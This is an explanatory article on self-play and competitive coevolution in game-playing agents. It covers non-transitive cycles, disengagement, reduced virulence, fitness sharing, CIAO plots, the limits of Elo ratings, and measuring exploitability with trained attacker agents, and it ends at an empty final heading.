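# Non-transitive cycles, exploiter agents and the failures of coevolution in self-play

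## How can an agent keep winning without getting better?

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against itself or its earlier versions. Competitive coevolution is the counterpart in evolutionary computing, the field that breeds programs by mutation and selection. A candidate gets to reproduce by beating other candidates, which are evolving at the same time. With either method, the designer doesn't have to define good play, because the program needs only opponents and a rule for deciding who won. TD-Gammon, IBM's 1992 backgammon program, learned by self-play, as did AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level at chess and Go.

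Self-play's appeal and its weakness both come from using wins to measure progress. A win shows only that an agent is better than its current opponent. Basic game theory explains how an agent can beat a long series of changing opponents without getting better overall.

### Strategies, payoffs and exploitability

A strategy is a complete rule for playing a game: what to do in every situation that can come up. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) say "policy" when a neural network carries out the rule. A payoff table lists the strategies down the side and again across the top, and each cell holds what the row strategy wins against the column strategy. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The game is also symmetric if both players have the same options, so that changing seats merely changes the sign of the score. Rock-paper-scissors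 is both:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Nobody could write out such a table for Go, but the same idea applies. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) treat each trained network as one strategy. The cell for two networks can then hold the probability that the first beats the second, minus one half, so an even match is zero.

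A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent, as paper does against rock. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution from which the player draws a strategy afresh for each game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is one that at least ties, on average, against every strategy.

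Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the amount that a best response wins against the strategy, beyond the value of the game (what each side gets when both play perfectly, which in a symmetric zero-sum game is zero). Take a player who throws rock with probability *r*, paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s*. Against this player:

- always throwing rock earns *s* − *p* per game,
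- always throwing paper earns *r* − *s*,
- always throwing scissors earns *p* − *r*.

The largest of these numbers is the player's exploitability. The three sum to zero, so the largest is never negative, and it is zero only when all three are, which requires *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3. The equal mixture is therefore the only strategy in rock-paper-scissors that nobody can exploit. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. Throwing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 1/4, because an opponent who always throws paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

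Zero exploitability only guarantees that a strategy won't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability averages zero against every opponent, even one who always throws rock and is easy to beat.

### Rock, paper, scissors, rock

Self-play, in the basic form that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, is a loop that starts with an agent, trains a new agent to do better against it, makes the new agent the next opponent, and repeats. The training step is an approximate search for a best response and can use either gradients or evolution.

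Now run the loop on rock-paper-scissors, with a learner good enough to find the exact best response each time.

| Generation | Strategy | Score against the previous generation | Score against the one before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | +1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Rock | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | Paper | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Every generation beats its predecessor in every game, so a rating computed only from those matches would rise for as long as training continued. Yet generation 4 plays the same strategy as generation 1, exploitability stays at its maximum, and each agent loses every game to the agent two generations before it. The unexploitable mixed strategy was available throughout, but the loop never reaches it because each round returns a single pure strategy chosen to beat the previous one.

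The learner here perfectly solved every problem it met, but it didn't get better overall because the problems repeat in a cycle. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article on the company's StarCraft II program, uses the same loop to explain what it calls forgetting, in which an agent keeps improving against its current self while losing the ability to beat a version it once beat.

The table also shows how late the cycle becomes visible. After two generations, the only result is that paper beats rock, which looks exactly like progress. Until someone trains scissors, the data contain no sign that rock was worth keeping. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that an agent that seems plainly worse than another may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully seen yet.

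In a second game, each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. If the learner starts at 7 and always goes one higher, the loop produces 8, 9, 10 and so on, and each new agent beats all of its ancestors, not only the latest. Exploitability does not distinguish the two games at this stage, but results against old opponents do. As long as there is a higher number to name, some opponent can beat the agent every time, so exploitability stays at 1. If the numbers are capped at 100, it drops to zero when the loop reaches 100.

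Game theorists call the number game transitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A game is non-transitive if any trio breaks this rule. Balduzzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every agent has a rating and the payoff between two agents is the difference of their ratings. Under this definition, the choice of opponent hardly matters, because whatever raises an agent's score against one player raises it against all.

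Self-play is useful even in a transitive game because real scores saturate. In the Elo system, which chess uses, the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating difference, and it flattens out as the gap grows. An agent that already wins almost every game against a fixed weak opponent therefore gets almost no signal about which changes help. Self-play keeps the opponent close to the agent's own level, where a small improvement still affects the results. But it assumes that beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too, and rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game in which that assumption fails.

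Which toy game a real game resembles depends partly on what the players can see. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where nothing is hidden, as in chess. With hidden information, as in poker, it can oscillate and leave policies that are easy to exploit. Even with perfect information, convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, so a network may still be exploitable when its training stops.

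### Scores that move with the opponent

In both toy games, an agent's fitness depends on the state of other evolving individuals, not on a fixed evaluation function. Pagie and Mitchell define coevolutionary search by this property. The other individuals may belong to the same population, which amounts to self-play, or to a second population with opposed interests, as with predators and prey.

Cartlidge's doctoral thesis, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), uses tennis to explain the appeal of coevolution. Counting a player's wins is far easier than writing a formula for tennis ability. Counting wins against a fixed panel of opponents makes scores comparable from year to year. But if everyone on the panel is right-handed, a player can score well with a trick that works only against right-handers, and selection will favor the trick. If the panel evolves too, the trick soon stops working, because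 the players who fall for it lose and drop out.

A win rate doesn't mean the same thing from one generation to the next, because the opponents change. If players win 70% of their matches in generation 10 and the same share or more in generation 1,000, we still can't tell whether they improved. Two populations climbing through the number game at the same pace would each win about half their matches forever, so their real progress would show up as a flat line. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, agents get a perfect score without improving overall. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study of simulated predator and prey robots, uses the term apparent progress for this second case, in which agents get better against their current opponents and worse against strategies that those opponents will take up later.

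### Sorting networks and their parasites

Relative scoring can be badly misleading, but it took hold in evolutionary computing through an experiment where it worked very well, on a problem that was not a game. Game-playing programs had already been practising against copies of themselves since the 1950s.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, set out to evolve a sorting network for 16 numbers on a parallel computer. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any input into order. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. The best known design for 16 numbers used 65 comparisons in 1962, then 63, then 62. In 1969 M. W. Green built one by hand with 60, which was still the record when Hillis began. His population held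 65,536 networks spread over a grid. Each started with the 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share, followed by random ones. The program scored each network by the share of test inputs it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half, and bred the survivors with their neighbours.

The best network to come out of this had 65 comparisons, which was the record of 1962. Hillis found two causes. Populations settled on a decent design and could not leave it without first getting worse. And the tests had gone stale: after the first few generations almost every viable network sorted almost every test case, so the scores hardly separated good networks from mediocre ones. (This is the flat end of the Elo curve again, met in practice.)

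Hillis then let the tests evolve too. He added a second population, which he called parasites, to the same grid. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was the number of those cases that the network at its location failed to sort. A network now did well by sorting its parasites' test cases. When many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exposed it spread, and those networks lost their advantage. Runs with fixed scoring had tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. With parasites, Hillis saw no such tendency even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

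It is harder to say how much of the gain from 65 to 61 came from the competition itself. Hillis compares the best result of each method, calls the findings preliminary, and notes that evolving the tests also reduced the computation per generation, so the runs could go on longer. Neither this method nor any since has beaten the hand-made design. Dobbelaere's catalogue of records, *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, still lists 60 as the best known size for 16 inputs, with a proven lower bound of 57. But a population that had been stuck began improving again, and Cartlidge credits the experiment with bringing coevolution into a field that had largely ignored it.

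Based on its structure, I think this case was favorable because sorting has an absolute standard, which most games lack. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, so 2¹⁶ (65,536) tests settle whether a 16-input network is correct. The parasites were only an efficient way to search for networks that meet this standard.

Hillis describes his populations as passing through waves of epidemic and immunity in a constant state of flux, which would describe rock-paper-scissors equally well. The exhaustive test shows that the flux led to improvement. Poker, StarCraft and tennis have no such test, so players can be judged only by their matches.

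Competitive training is meant to produce an arms race, in which each side's advances force the other to advance. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* cites four less desirable outcomes that the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described in 1979: one side drives the other extinct, one side reaches its optimum and keeps the other from reaching its own, both settle into a local optimum, or both cycle endlessly through strategies, abandoning and rediscovering them. An agent can keep beating its rivals under several of these outcomes. Its winning record therefore doesn't establish whether competition has produced robust skill, which holds up against opponents the agent has never met, or a series of exploits, each of which beats the last opponent but is vulnerable to the next.

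## What goes wrong when populations evolve against each other?

Two populations that evolve against each other can keep recording wins while they cycle through the same strategies (cycling), lose old skills (forgetting), neglect most of the game (over-specialisation), stop affecting each other (disengagement) or settle into a draw (mediocre stable states). *Coevolutionary Statics*, a slide presentation on coevolution theory, attributes several of these failures to the search's lack of objective information about how good a player is.

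In most games the experimenter has no objective information either, which makes the failures hard to study. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, solved this with "number games" simple enough for the experimenter to know each player's true quality, while the algorithm is given only wins and losses. The simplest is again the game in which the higher number wins, but here a player is a string of 100 bits and its number is the count of ones. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with access to the number would solve this easily. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, report that in the competitive version two populations of 25, in which each player met 15 members of the other side, drove each other to the maximum. Wins and losses can therefore be enough, but small changes to this set-up produce the failures.

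### Cycling and forgetting

Another of the games gives each player several numbers and compares two players only on the number where they differ least. Whoever is higher there wins. With two numbers each, this rule already produces rock-paper-scissors:

| Contest | Gap on first number | Gap on second number | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) against (4,5) | 3 | 1 | Second: 6 against 5 | (1,6) |
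| (4,5) against (2,4) | 2 | 1 | Second: 5 against 4 | (4,5) |
| (2,4) against (1,6) | 1 | 2 | First: 2 against 1 | (2,4) |

Suppose a population starts at (4,5), moves to (1,6) because (1,6) beats (4,5), and then moves to (2,4) because (2,4) beats (1,6). It has won twice but is now lower on both numbers than when it started.

The rule can reward a player for getting worse. A player at (3,7) loses to one at (4,5) because their first numbers are closer together than their second numbers, and 3 is less than 4. If the 3 drops to 1, the second numbers become the closer pair, and (1,7) wins because 7 is greater than 5. In the runs Noble describes, this game pushed objective fitness down, and he notes that random drift was not the reason.

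A cycle in the rules doesn't always do this much damage. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) says only that non-transitivity is "supposed to be" a main reason for poor progress. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed the same two-number game with about the simplest learner possible. It holds one strategy, tries a small random change, and keeps the change if the new version beats the old one. They proved that if the numbers have no upper limit, they rise at a constant average speed. A winning change has to raise whichever number changed least, while the other number is as likely to rise as to fall, so winning changes raise the numbers slightly on average.

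The same learner does worse in other games. If the winning directions balance exactly, it wanders at random, and larger populations don't help. In a deceptive game it moves steadily toward strategies that lose to its own ancestors, although picking the best of many changes at each step prevents this. When the numbers have an upper limit, the learner approaches the best possible corner but never settles there, because the changes that raise both numbers run out, and most of those that still win raise one number a little and lower the other by more.

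Cycles can also arise when a trait that helps in competition has disadvantages of its own. Cartlidge retells an example from Dawkins and Krebs in which predators grow to swallow prey and prey grow to avoid being swallowed. Large bodies take more resources to sustain, and eventually one side can't grow any further. Its size is then only a burden, so selection shrinks it quickly, and the race can start again.

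A population can forget an ability even without a cycle, because selection preserves the ability only while some current opponent exploits its absence. If nobody in a population of tennis players uses drop shots any more, opponents who can't return them reproduce as well as those who can, and mutation gradually wears the ability away. Drop shots then become worth playing again. When this repeats, the population is cycling, which is why many designers keep old champions as opponents.

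### Over-specialisation

A player over-specialises when it perfects whatever beats its current opponents and neglects the rest of the game. Cartlidge imagines tennis players whose opponents react slowly. Hitting harder wins, so each generation hits harder but loses accuracy and stamina. The players end up badly prepared for an all-round opponent.

Watson and Pollack's game for illustrating this failure compares two players on the number where they differ most, and the player with the higher score on that number wins. With only two numbers the rule is harmless, because the player with the larger lead also has the higher total. With ten numbers, each from 0 to 10, the rule favours extremes. If a specialist with 10 on the first number and 0 on the other nine meets an all-rounder with 4 on everything, the gap is 6 on the first number and 4 on each of the others. The specialist therefore wins,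 with a total of 10 against 40. A uniform all-rounder beats this specialist only if it scores more than 5 on everything, and all-rounders have to survive selection until they reach that level.

Noble reports that in the runs with ten numbers, the populations specialised on a few numbers at a time and true generalists never evolved. This happens because only the number with the widest gap affects a result, so small losses on the others don't change it. Once everybody has caught up on that number, a different one decides the contests, and the first can decay until the gaps there are again the widest. Over-specialisation therefore leads to forgetting, and it can also lead to cycling. For example, with three numbers each, (10,0,0) beats (4,4,4), which beats (5,6,0), which beats (10,0,0).

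### Disengagement

Disengagement requires only an imbalance between the populations, not a cycle or a second number. Suppose one population consists of learners and the other of testers (often called hosts and parasites in the literature). If every tester beats every learner, all learners score 0 and all testers score 1. An algorithm that lets the best of a few candidates reproduce then has to break the tie at random, so every learner can expect the same number of offspring, whatever its genes, and selection becomes random drift.

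Mutation continues, however, and in a good population most mutations do harm. In Cartlidge's version of the simplest number game, each bit mutates with a probability of 3% per generation, and a mutated bit in a learner becomes a one or a zero with equal chance. Without selection, the expected share of ones *p* changes each generation to

*p*′ = 0.97*p* + 0.03 × 0.5.

The distance between the proportion of ones and one half shrinks by 3% per generation, so it halves about every 23 generations. Learners that had nearly reached 100 ones fall back toward 50.

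Selection drives the populations toward disengagement. Just before they disengage, only the few testers that some learners can beat still separate better learners from worse ones. But these testers also have the lowest scores, so they leave few offspring, and unbeatable testers replace them.

Disengagement also depends on how many opponents each player meets. Watson and Pollack's populations, which had reached the maximum with 15 opponents per player, periodically disengaged when each player met only one. If a draw counts as half a point, 15 contests allow 31 different scores and a single contest allows three, so ties are far more common with a single contest. Cartlidge calls this weaker form contingent disengagement, because the players would have received different scores if they had met other opponents from the same population.

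Even success can cause disengagement. Once a population of sorting networks sorts every list, all test lists score equally badly and start to drift. They probably get easier, and then they no longer expose harmful mutations in the networks. The networks can then lose the ability to sort every list, even though no test list has improved.

### Mediocre stable states

Disengaged populations drift because selection has nothing to act on. In a mediocre stable state, selection still operates, but it keeps both populations at a low level of skill.

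The usual explanation is collusion, which here means that both sides' scores favour the same arrangement, without either side intending it. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players who take turns playing white. They can try to win every game, or they can all deliberately lose as black, which guarantees each of them half the points. This is a weak example of stability, since a player who started trying to win as black could only gain.

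In a coin-guessing game, one population produces heads or tails and the other predicts them. Ideally, the producers are unpredictable and every predictor guesses both outcomes equally often, which gives each side half the points. But the scores are the same if half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. If the producers start to favour one outcome, the predictors who always guess it score more, which pushes the producers back towards an even mix. Yet each of these specialised predictors would lose every round to an opponent who always produces the other outcome.

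Learners and testers can also collude directly if easy tests benefit both. Cartlidge gives the example of English school tests, whose results feed into league tables. Teachers whose jobs may depend on the results gain as much from inflated marks as their pupils do, and in 2001 eleven primary schools had their results annulled over doubts that the work was the pupils' own. As of 2004, Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically against mediocre stable states. Backgammon programs seem to have largely avoided them, perhaps because of the dice.

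A game's rules don't determine which failure will occur. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack show that one type of algorithm can fail in two ways on the smallest-difference game, through disengagement and through what they call lock-in. They recorded whole populations because tracking only each generation's best player can miss such failures.

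### Reduced virulence

Cartlidge and his supervisor, Seth Bullock, developed a remedy aimed at disengagement and took the idea from disease. The myxoma virus killed more than 99% of infected rabbits when Australia introduced it in 1950, but it became milder over the following years. A strain that kills too fast leaves itself little time to spread. Testers in a computer normally have no such reason for restraint, because every additional win raises their fitness. Reduced virulence changes the reward to

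*f*(*x*, *v*) = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*².

Here *x* is the tester's score divided by the best tester's score in that generation, and *v*, the virulence, is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The curve is a parabola that reaches its peak of 1 at *x* = *v*. If the best tester wins all its contests, *x* is simply the share of contests won:

| Share of contests won | Reward at *v* = 1 | Reward at *v* = 0.75 | Reward at *v* = 0.5 |
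|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At *v* = 0.75, a tester that wins 75% of its contests gets the full reward, while one that always wins gets 0.89, the same as one that wins half. Even this small penalty affects selection, because in these experiments the highest scorer in a group of five always reproduces, whatever the margin. At *v* = 1, testers rank in the same order as they would by number of wins. Values below 0.5 would reward testers for losing more often than they win, which amounts to cooperating with the learners.

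Cartlidge first tried this on the simplest number game, with mutation biased in the testers' favour. Both populations had 25 members, all starting as strings of zeros, and each member met five opponents. A mutated bit became a one with a probability of 0.75 or 0.9 in testers, compared with 0.5 in learners. In a typical run with the smaller bias and *v* = 1, the populations disengaged around generations 150 to 175 and again from 250 to 500. With *v* = 0.75 from the start they stayed engaged throughout, and switching to *v* = 0.75 at generation 250 prevented the second disengagement. With the larger bias and *v* = 1, they disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged, whereas *v* = 0.75 from the start kept them engaged. Averaged over 50 runs per setting, lower virulence led to fewer disengaged generations, especially when the testers' advantage was large.

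Drift explains why only the first pair re-engaged. Without selection, learners hover around 50 ones, while testers hover around 75 in the first pair and 90 in the second. Chance will occasionally bridge the first gap, which is about four standard deviations, but is far less likely to bridge the second, which is about seven.

Reduced virulence can't close such a gap. If every tester wins every contest, *x* is 1 for all of them, and the formula gives them equal rewards at any *v*. Cartlidge did 30 runs at each of three values of *v*, starting from populations that were already apart, and found no difference in the time until they first met. The value of *v* matters as soon as they meet. A tester that loses one of its five contests has *x* = 0.8. At *v* = 0.75 its reward is 0.996, against 0.889 for the others, so its descendants spread. At *v* = 1 it gets the lowest reward, and the populations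 are likely to separate again.

The remedy also has a price. To measure it, Cartlidge had a single population compete against itself, which kept it engaged at any setting. After 600 generations, the average share of ones over 30 runs was:

- 99.1% at *v* = 1,
- 94.8% at *v* = 0.75,
- 75.1% at *v* = 0.5.

Testers that hold back too much let the learners stagnate, so this remedy for disengagement can create a mediocre stable state. Disengagement may still be worse, because a long one can leave learners worse off than no competition would. Learners that faced randomly generated testers reached about 60% ones, and learners coevolving at *v* = 0.75 reached roughly 30 points more, but disengaged learners fell to about 50%.

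In a harder test, Cartlidge evolved sorting networks of 45 comparisons for 13 numbers against testers that each held 40 lists, with populations of 25 to 225 and 30 runs per condition. He measured the best networks on every possible input. Virulence settings of 0.75 and 0.5 did significantly better than *v* = 1, most of all in small populations. When opponents came from anywhere in the population, ordinary coevolution wasn't significantly better than random tests until the populations reached 100, and the benefit of lower virulence shrank as they grew. That fits the theory, since larger populations disengage less, but Cartlidge calls the results suggestive, not conclusive, because such a complex problem is hard to analyse.

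No known formula gives the right *v* in advance. It should be as high as possible without losing engagement, so a large advantage for the testers calls for a low value. But the advantage can shrink or change sides during a run, as when the networks are nearly perfect and the testers struggle to find their faults. Cartlidge therefore tried adjusting *v* automatically, according to the proportion of possible scores that occurred in the population. One version set *v* equal to that proportion, with a minimum of 0.5. It reached 99.2% ones in the self-matched number game, as good as full virulence, and rarely disengaged in the tilted game. On sorting networks, it did no better than a fixed 0.5 or 0.75. The proportion there mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, so the rule kept *v* at its minimum nearly all the time.

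### Fitness sharing and diversity

Competitive fitness sharing, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1995, addresses over-specialisation. Each opponent is worth one point, divided equally among the players that beat it. If nine learners beat only the first of two testers and a tenth learner beats only the second, counting wins gives all ten the same score. With sharing, the nine get 1/9 of a point each and the tenth gets a whole point, so its rare skill survives even though it is of little use to the population yet.

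Sharing keeps skills in the population but doesn't combine them in one player. It also does nothing about full disengagement, because if no learner beats any tester, there are no points to share, and if every learner beats every tester, they all get equal shares.

Cartlidge compared sharing with reduced virulence in a more elaborate coin game. Every player is a string of 100 letters, H or T. The tester tosses a coin that favours heads if the tester has more Hs and tails if it has more Ts. After heads, the learner must match at least 30 of the tester's Hs, and after tails at least 30 of its Ts. Against a tester with 50 of each, a learner made entirely of Hs always wins on heads and always loses on tails. A learner with a random half-and-half mix matches about 25 letters either way and usually loses both. Generalists are therefore possible but difficult to evolve. With 50 players on each side,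 typical runs went as follows:

| | Wins counted | Wins shared |
|---|---|---|
| ***v* = 1** | Learners cycle between mostly H and mostly T, with some disengagement | Learners split into H and T specialists and stay there |
| ***v* = 0.5** | Learners become generalists | Learners split into specialists, then become generalists |

Sharing stopped the cycling, but the population settled into a mediocre stable state in which it won about half its contests and every individual was easy to beat. Holding back the testers produced generalists, because a learner could succeed without committing entirely to one side of the coin. These are single illustrative runs of an invented game, so they show what each remedy can do but not how often it will. The setting *v* = 0.5 also worked well here, but in the number game it held learners at three quarters of the maximum.

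Other methods protect diversity by restricting who competes with whom, as Hillis's grid did by location. In Cartlidge's sorting-network runs, a grid gave the testers a further advantage, because they repeatedly met the same families of networks and could specialise against them. Diversity also doesn't guarantee engagement. A varied population of learners can still lose every contest, and drift may make it more varied while it gets worse. Juillé and Pollack had this problem when they evolved rules for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours. They were already using fitness sharing, but still had to reward testers for not becoming too hard for the learners.

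## How can one tell whether rivals are really improving?

Plotting a system's score over time is the usual way to monitor learning, but it doesn't reliably show improvement when the opponents are learning too. A flat line could equally mean that both sides are steadily improving, that they are going round in a cycle, or that neither is making progress. A rising line could mean that one side has improved or that the other has got worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such graphs "effectively meaningless".

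A meaningful comparison needs opponents that stay the same. Past opponents are the easiest to get, because a computer, unlike nature, can store them and bring them back.

### Matches against ancestors

In 1995, Cliff and Miller tested simulated pursuers and evaders against their opponents' ancestors and plotted the results in a chart they called "current individual versus ancestral opponent", or CIAO. The experimenter saves the best player (the champion) of every generation in both populations. After the run, each champion of population A plays population B's champions from its own generation and every earlier one. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid.

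Here is the grid for two populations that go round rock-paper-scissors together, with + for a win by A:

| A's champion | B1: rock | B2: paper | B3: scissors | B4: rock | B5: paper | B6: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1: rock** | 0 | | | | | |
| **A2: paper** | + | 0 | | | | |
| **A3: scissors** | − | + | 0 | | | |
| **A4: rock** | 0 | − | + | 0 | | |
| **A5: paper** | + | 0 | − | + | 0 | |
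| **A6: scissors** | − | + | 0 | − | + | 0 |

The result depends only on how many generations separate the two players, so equal results line up diagonally. A regular cycle should therefore appear as diagonal bands. Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradation, because older opponents lose more heavily.

Of the 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten were an irregular patchwork of rectangles, which they call tartan. None had regular diagonal bands. Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested this interpretation on rock-paper-scissors, where cycles are expected.

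In the first experiment, a player was three probabilities, one for each move. The two populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands, which became clear after image processing. In the second, a player was a small machine that chose each move based on the opponent's previous moves. The populations still cycled, but the plot had a tartan pattern. Most mutations now either left a player's behaviour unchanged or changed it abruptly, so the wait for a counter-strategy varied. At one point, population A's champions were losing with rock against paper at generation 23 and didn't find scissors until generation 37. While neither side changes, every match has the same result, which produces a rectangle in the plot.

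The third experiment used the same machines but picked parents at random, so there was no selection. Its plot was also tartan, which means we can't tell cycling from random drift from a tartan plot.

Cartlidge and Bullock distinguished cycling from drift by marking the generations in which certain events occurred. In the second experiment, whenever B's champion switched to rock, A's champion later switched to paper. Drift produced no such order. But this check requires knowing which events to look for, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors and much harder with, for example, a pair of robots.

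### Tournaments between generations

A CIAO plot shows only how each champion performs against opponents from its own and earlier generations. The master tournament, which Nolfi and Floreano used for predator and prey robots, also pits each champion against opponents from later generations. For *N* generations this takes *N*² contests.

Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, applied it to simulated creatures, made of blocks, that compete to end up closer to a cube. Their runs lasted 500 generations, so a full tournament would have needed 250,000 contests. They used only about every tenth champion, which cut the number to 2,500 and made the long-term patterns easier to see.

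In one run, the second population had a champion around generation 110 that could beat every champion sampled from the first population over the entire run. A new creature replaced it after doing slightly better against the current opponent. The first population then found a counter-strategy to the newcomer and took the lead. A CIAO plot made at the time of the replacement could not have revealed the mistake, because the opponents needed to reveal it did not exist yet.

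Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament takes less computation. It starts a list of dominant players with the first generation's champion and adds a later champion only if it beats everyone already on the list. In the number game, each higher number joins. In rock-paper-scissors, the list starts with rock and adds paper, but scissors can't join because it loses to rock, so continued cycling isn't counted as progress.

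The last player on the list isn't necessarily the best. Paper stays at the top here even though scissors beats it. Miconi and Channon also point out that reducing a run to a short list throws away a lot of information, and that it isn't clear how well the list represents the whole run.

### Progress against whom?

All these methods use players from a single run, so they can't show how a champion would do against strategies that the run never produced. Miconi's *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009) attributes much of the confusion about coevolution to a failure to separate three kinds of progress:

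- local progress is better performance against current opponents,
- historical progress is better performance against previous opponents,
- global progress is better performance against all possible opponents.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how local and historical progress can occur without global progress. If a population switches from rock to paper while its opponents have only ever played rock, it does better against both current and past opponents. But against the full set of moves, paper has one win, one draw and one loss, just as rock does. Simione and Nolfi (2019) note that even prolonged progress against competitors doesn't necessarily imply global progress.

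Miconi and Channon found the same gap in their creatures when they tested champions from two runs against each other's populations. In one run, some champions of the first population beat every opponent from their own run, while in the other run none of the first population's champions did. Yet after the first ten sampled generations, the population without perfect records did much better in the combined test. The population with perfect records had apparently faced weaker opponents.

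In an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano, one set of robots had to face earlier champions as well as current ones. These robots became more reliable at beating their own ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances they lost to robots that had trained only against current champions. Robots can therefore improve against past opponents yet play worse against outsiders. Testing against opponents from other runs is a sensible check for this, although it covers only the strategies that those runs found.

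### What an Elo rating leaves out

With many players available, it is tempting to reduce all their results to a single rating each. The Elo system gives each player *v* a rating *f*(*v*) and predicts that *v* beats *w* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)))),

where *α* sets the scale. This can't express a cycle. For rock to be the favourite against scissors, scissors against paper and paper against rock, each rating would have to be higher than the next, all the way round to the first.

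If one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts an even chance in every match, although every result is certain.

If a second scissors player joins, rock has two wins and one loss, paper has one win and two losses, and each scissors player has a win, a loss and a draw. On the usual chess scale, the ratings that fit these results place rock about 92 points above scissors and paper about 92 points below. These ratings predict that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, but rock still loses every game to paper. The extra scissors player changed the ratings even though nobody changed how they play.

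A player's rating can rise just because the field contains more opponents that it happens to beat. This matters whenever an agent is rated on matches against other agents from its own training run. Elo works well when a game is mostly transitive, but the ratings alone don't show whether it is.

### Training an attacker

Exploitability measures how a strategy does against the opponent that does best against it, so it doesn't depend on which other agents are in the population. If the two seats in a game differ, as in poker, where one player acts first, exploitability is usually calculated by adding what a best response wins from each seat (a total called NashConv) and dividing by two.

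Finding the exact best response means going through the whole game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an attacker instead. They freeze the agent under test, making it a fixed part of the environment, and use reinforcement learning and search to find a strategy that beats it. The search uses the frozen agent's policy to infer what hidden cards the agent may hold.

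The attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win, since a better attacker may exist. To see how close the bound comes, Timbers and colleagues used a restricted version of no-limit hold'em and three crude strategies with known exploitability. They also ran local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a poker-specific rule of thumb. The table gives NashConv in big blinds (a standard bet) per game:

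| Strategy under test | True value | Found by trained attacker | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Play at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained attacker found only 69% of the true value against a player who always calls. Local best response did better there because its rule of thumb assumes the opponent will always call, but it found only 65% against random play. Using several kinds of attacker and keeping the highest result would give a tighter bound than either method alone.

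Even an imperfect attacker can find weaknesses that ordinary matches miss. Timbers and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train an agent on Leduc poker, a game small enough for exact calculation. The agent lost 0.72 per game to a nearly unexploitable opponent. A best response would have won about 2.39 per game against the A2C agent, slightly more than against a player who moves at random. The strong opponent missed most of this gain because an equilibrium strategy is designed to limit its own losses rather than exploit an opponent's weaknesses. An attacker trained against the A2C agent achieved 93% of the best response's value.

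A failed attack is harder to interpret. In chess, the attacker learned to exploit an AlphaZero-style agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions with 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game by chance, and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions may have been just as beatable by an attacker that started with some skill. (The same method did succeed against their Go program.)

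Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one brilliant line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best response wins every game against both. Timbers and colleagues suggest recording both exploitability and how much training the attacker needs.

This approach takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, the attacker took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation does in 30 microseconds, and each large experiment used 68 specialised processors for a day. *ApproxED* (2023) nevertheless uses learned best responses during training, adjusting strategies to reduce their estimated exploitability. An agent trained this way can still have weaknesses that the learned responses fail to find.

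### Comparing whole populations

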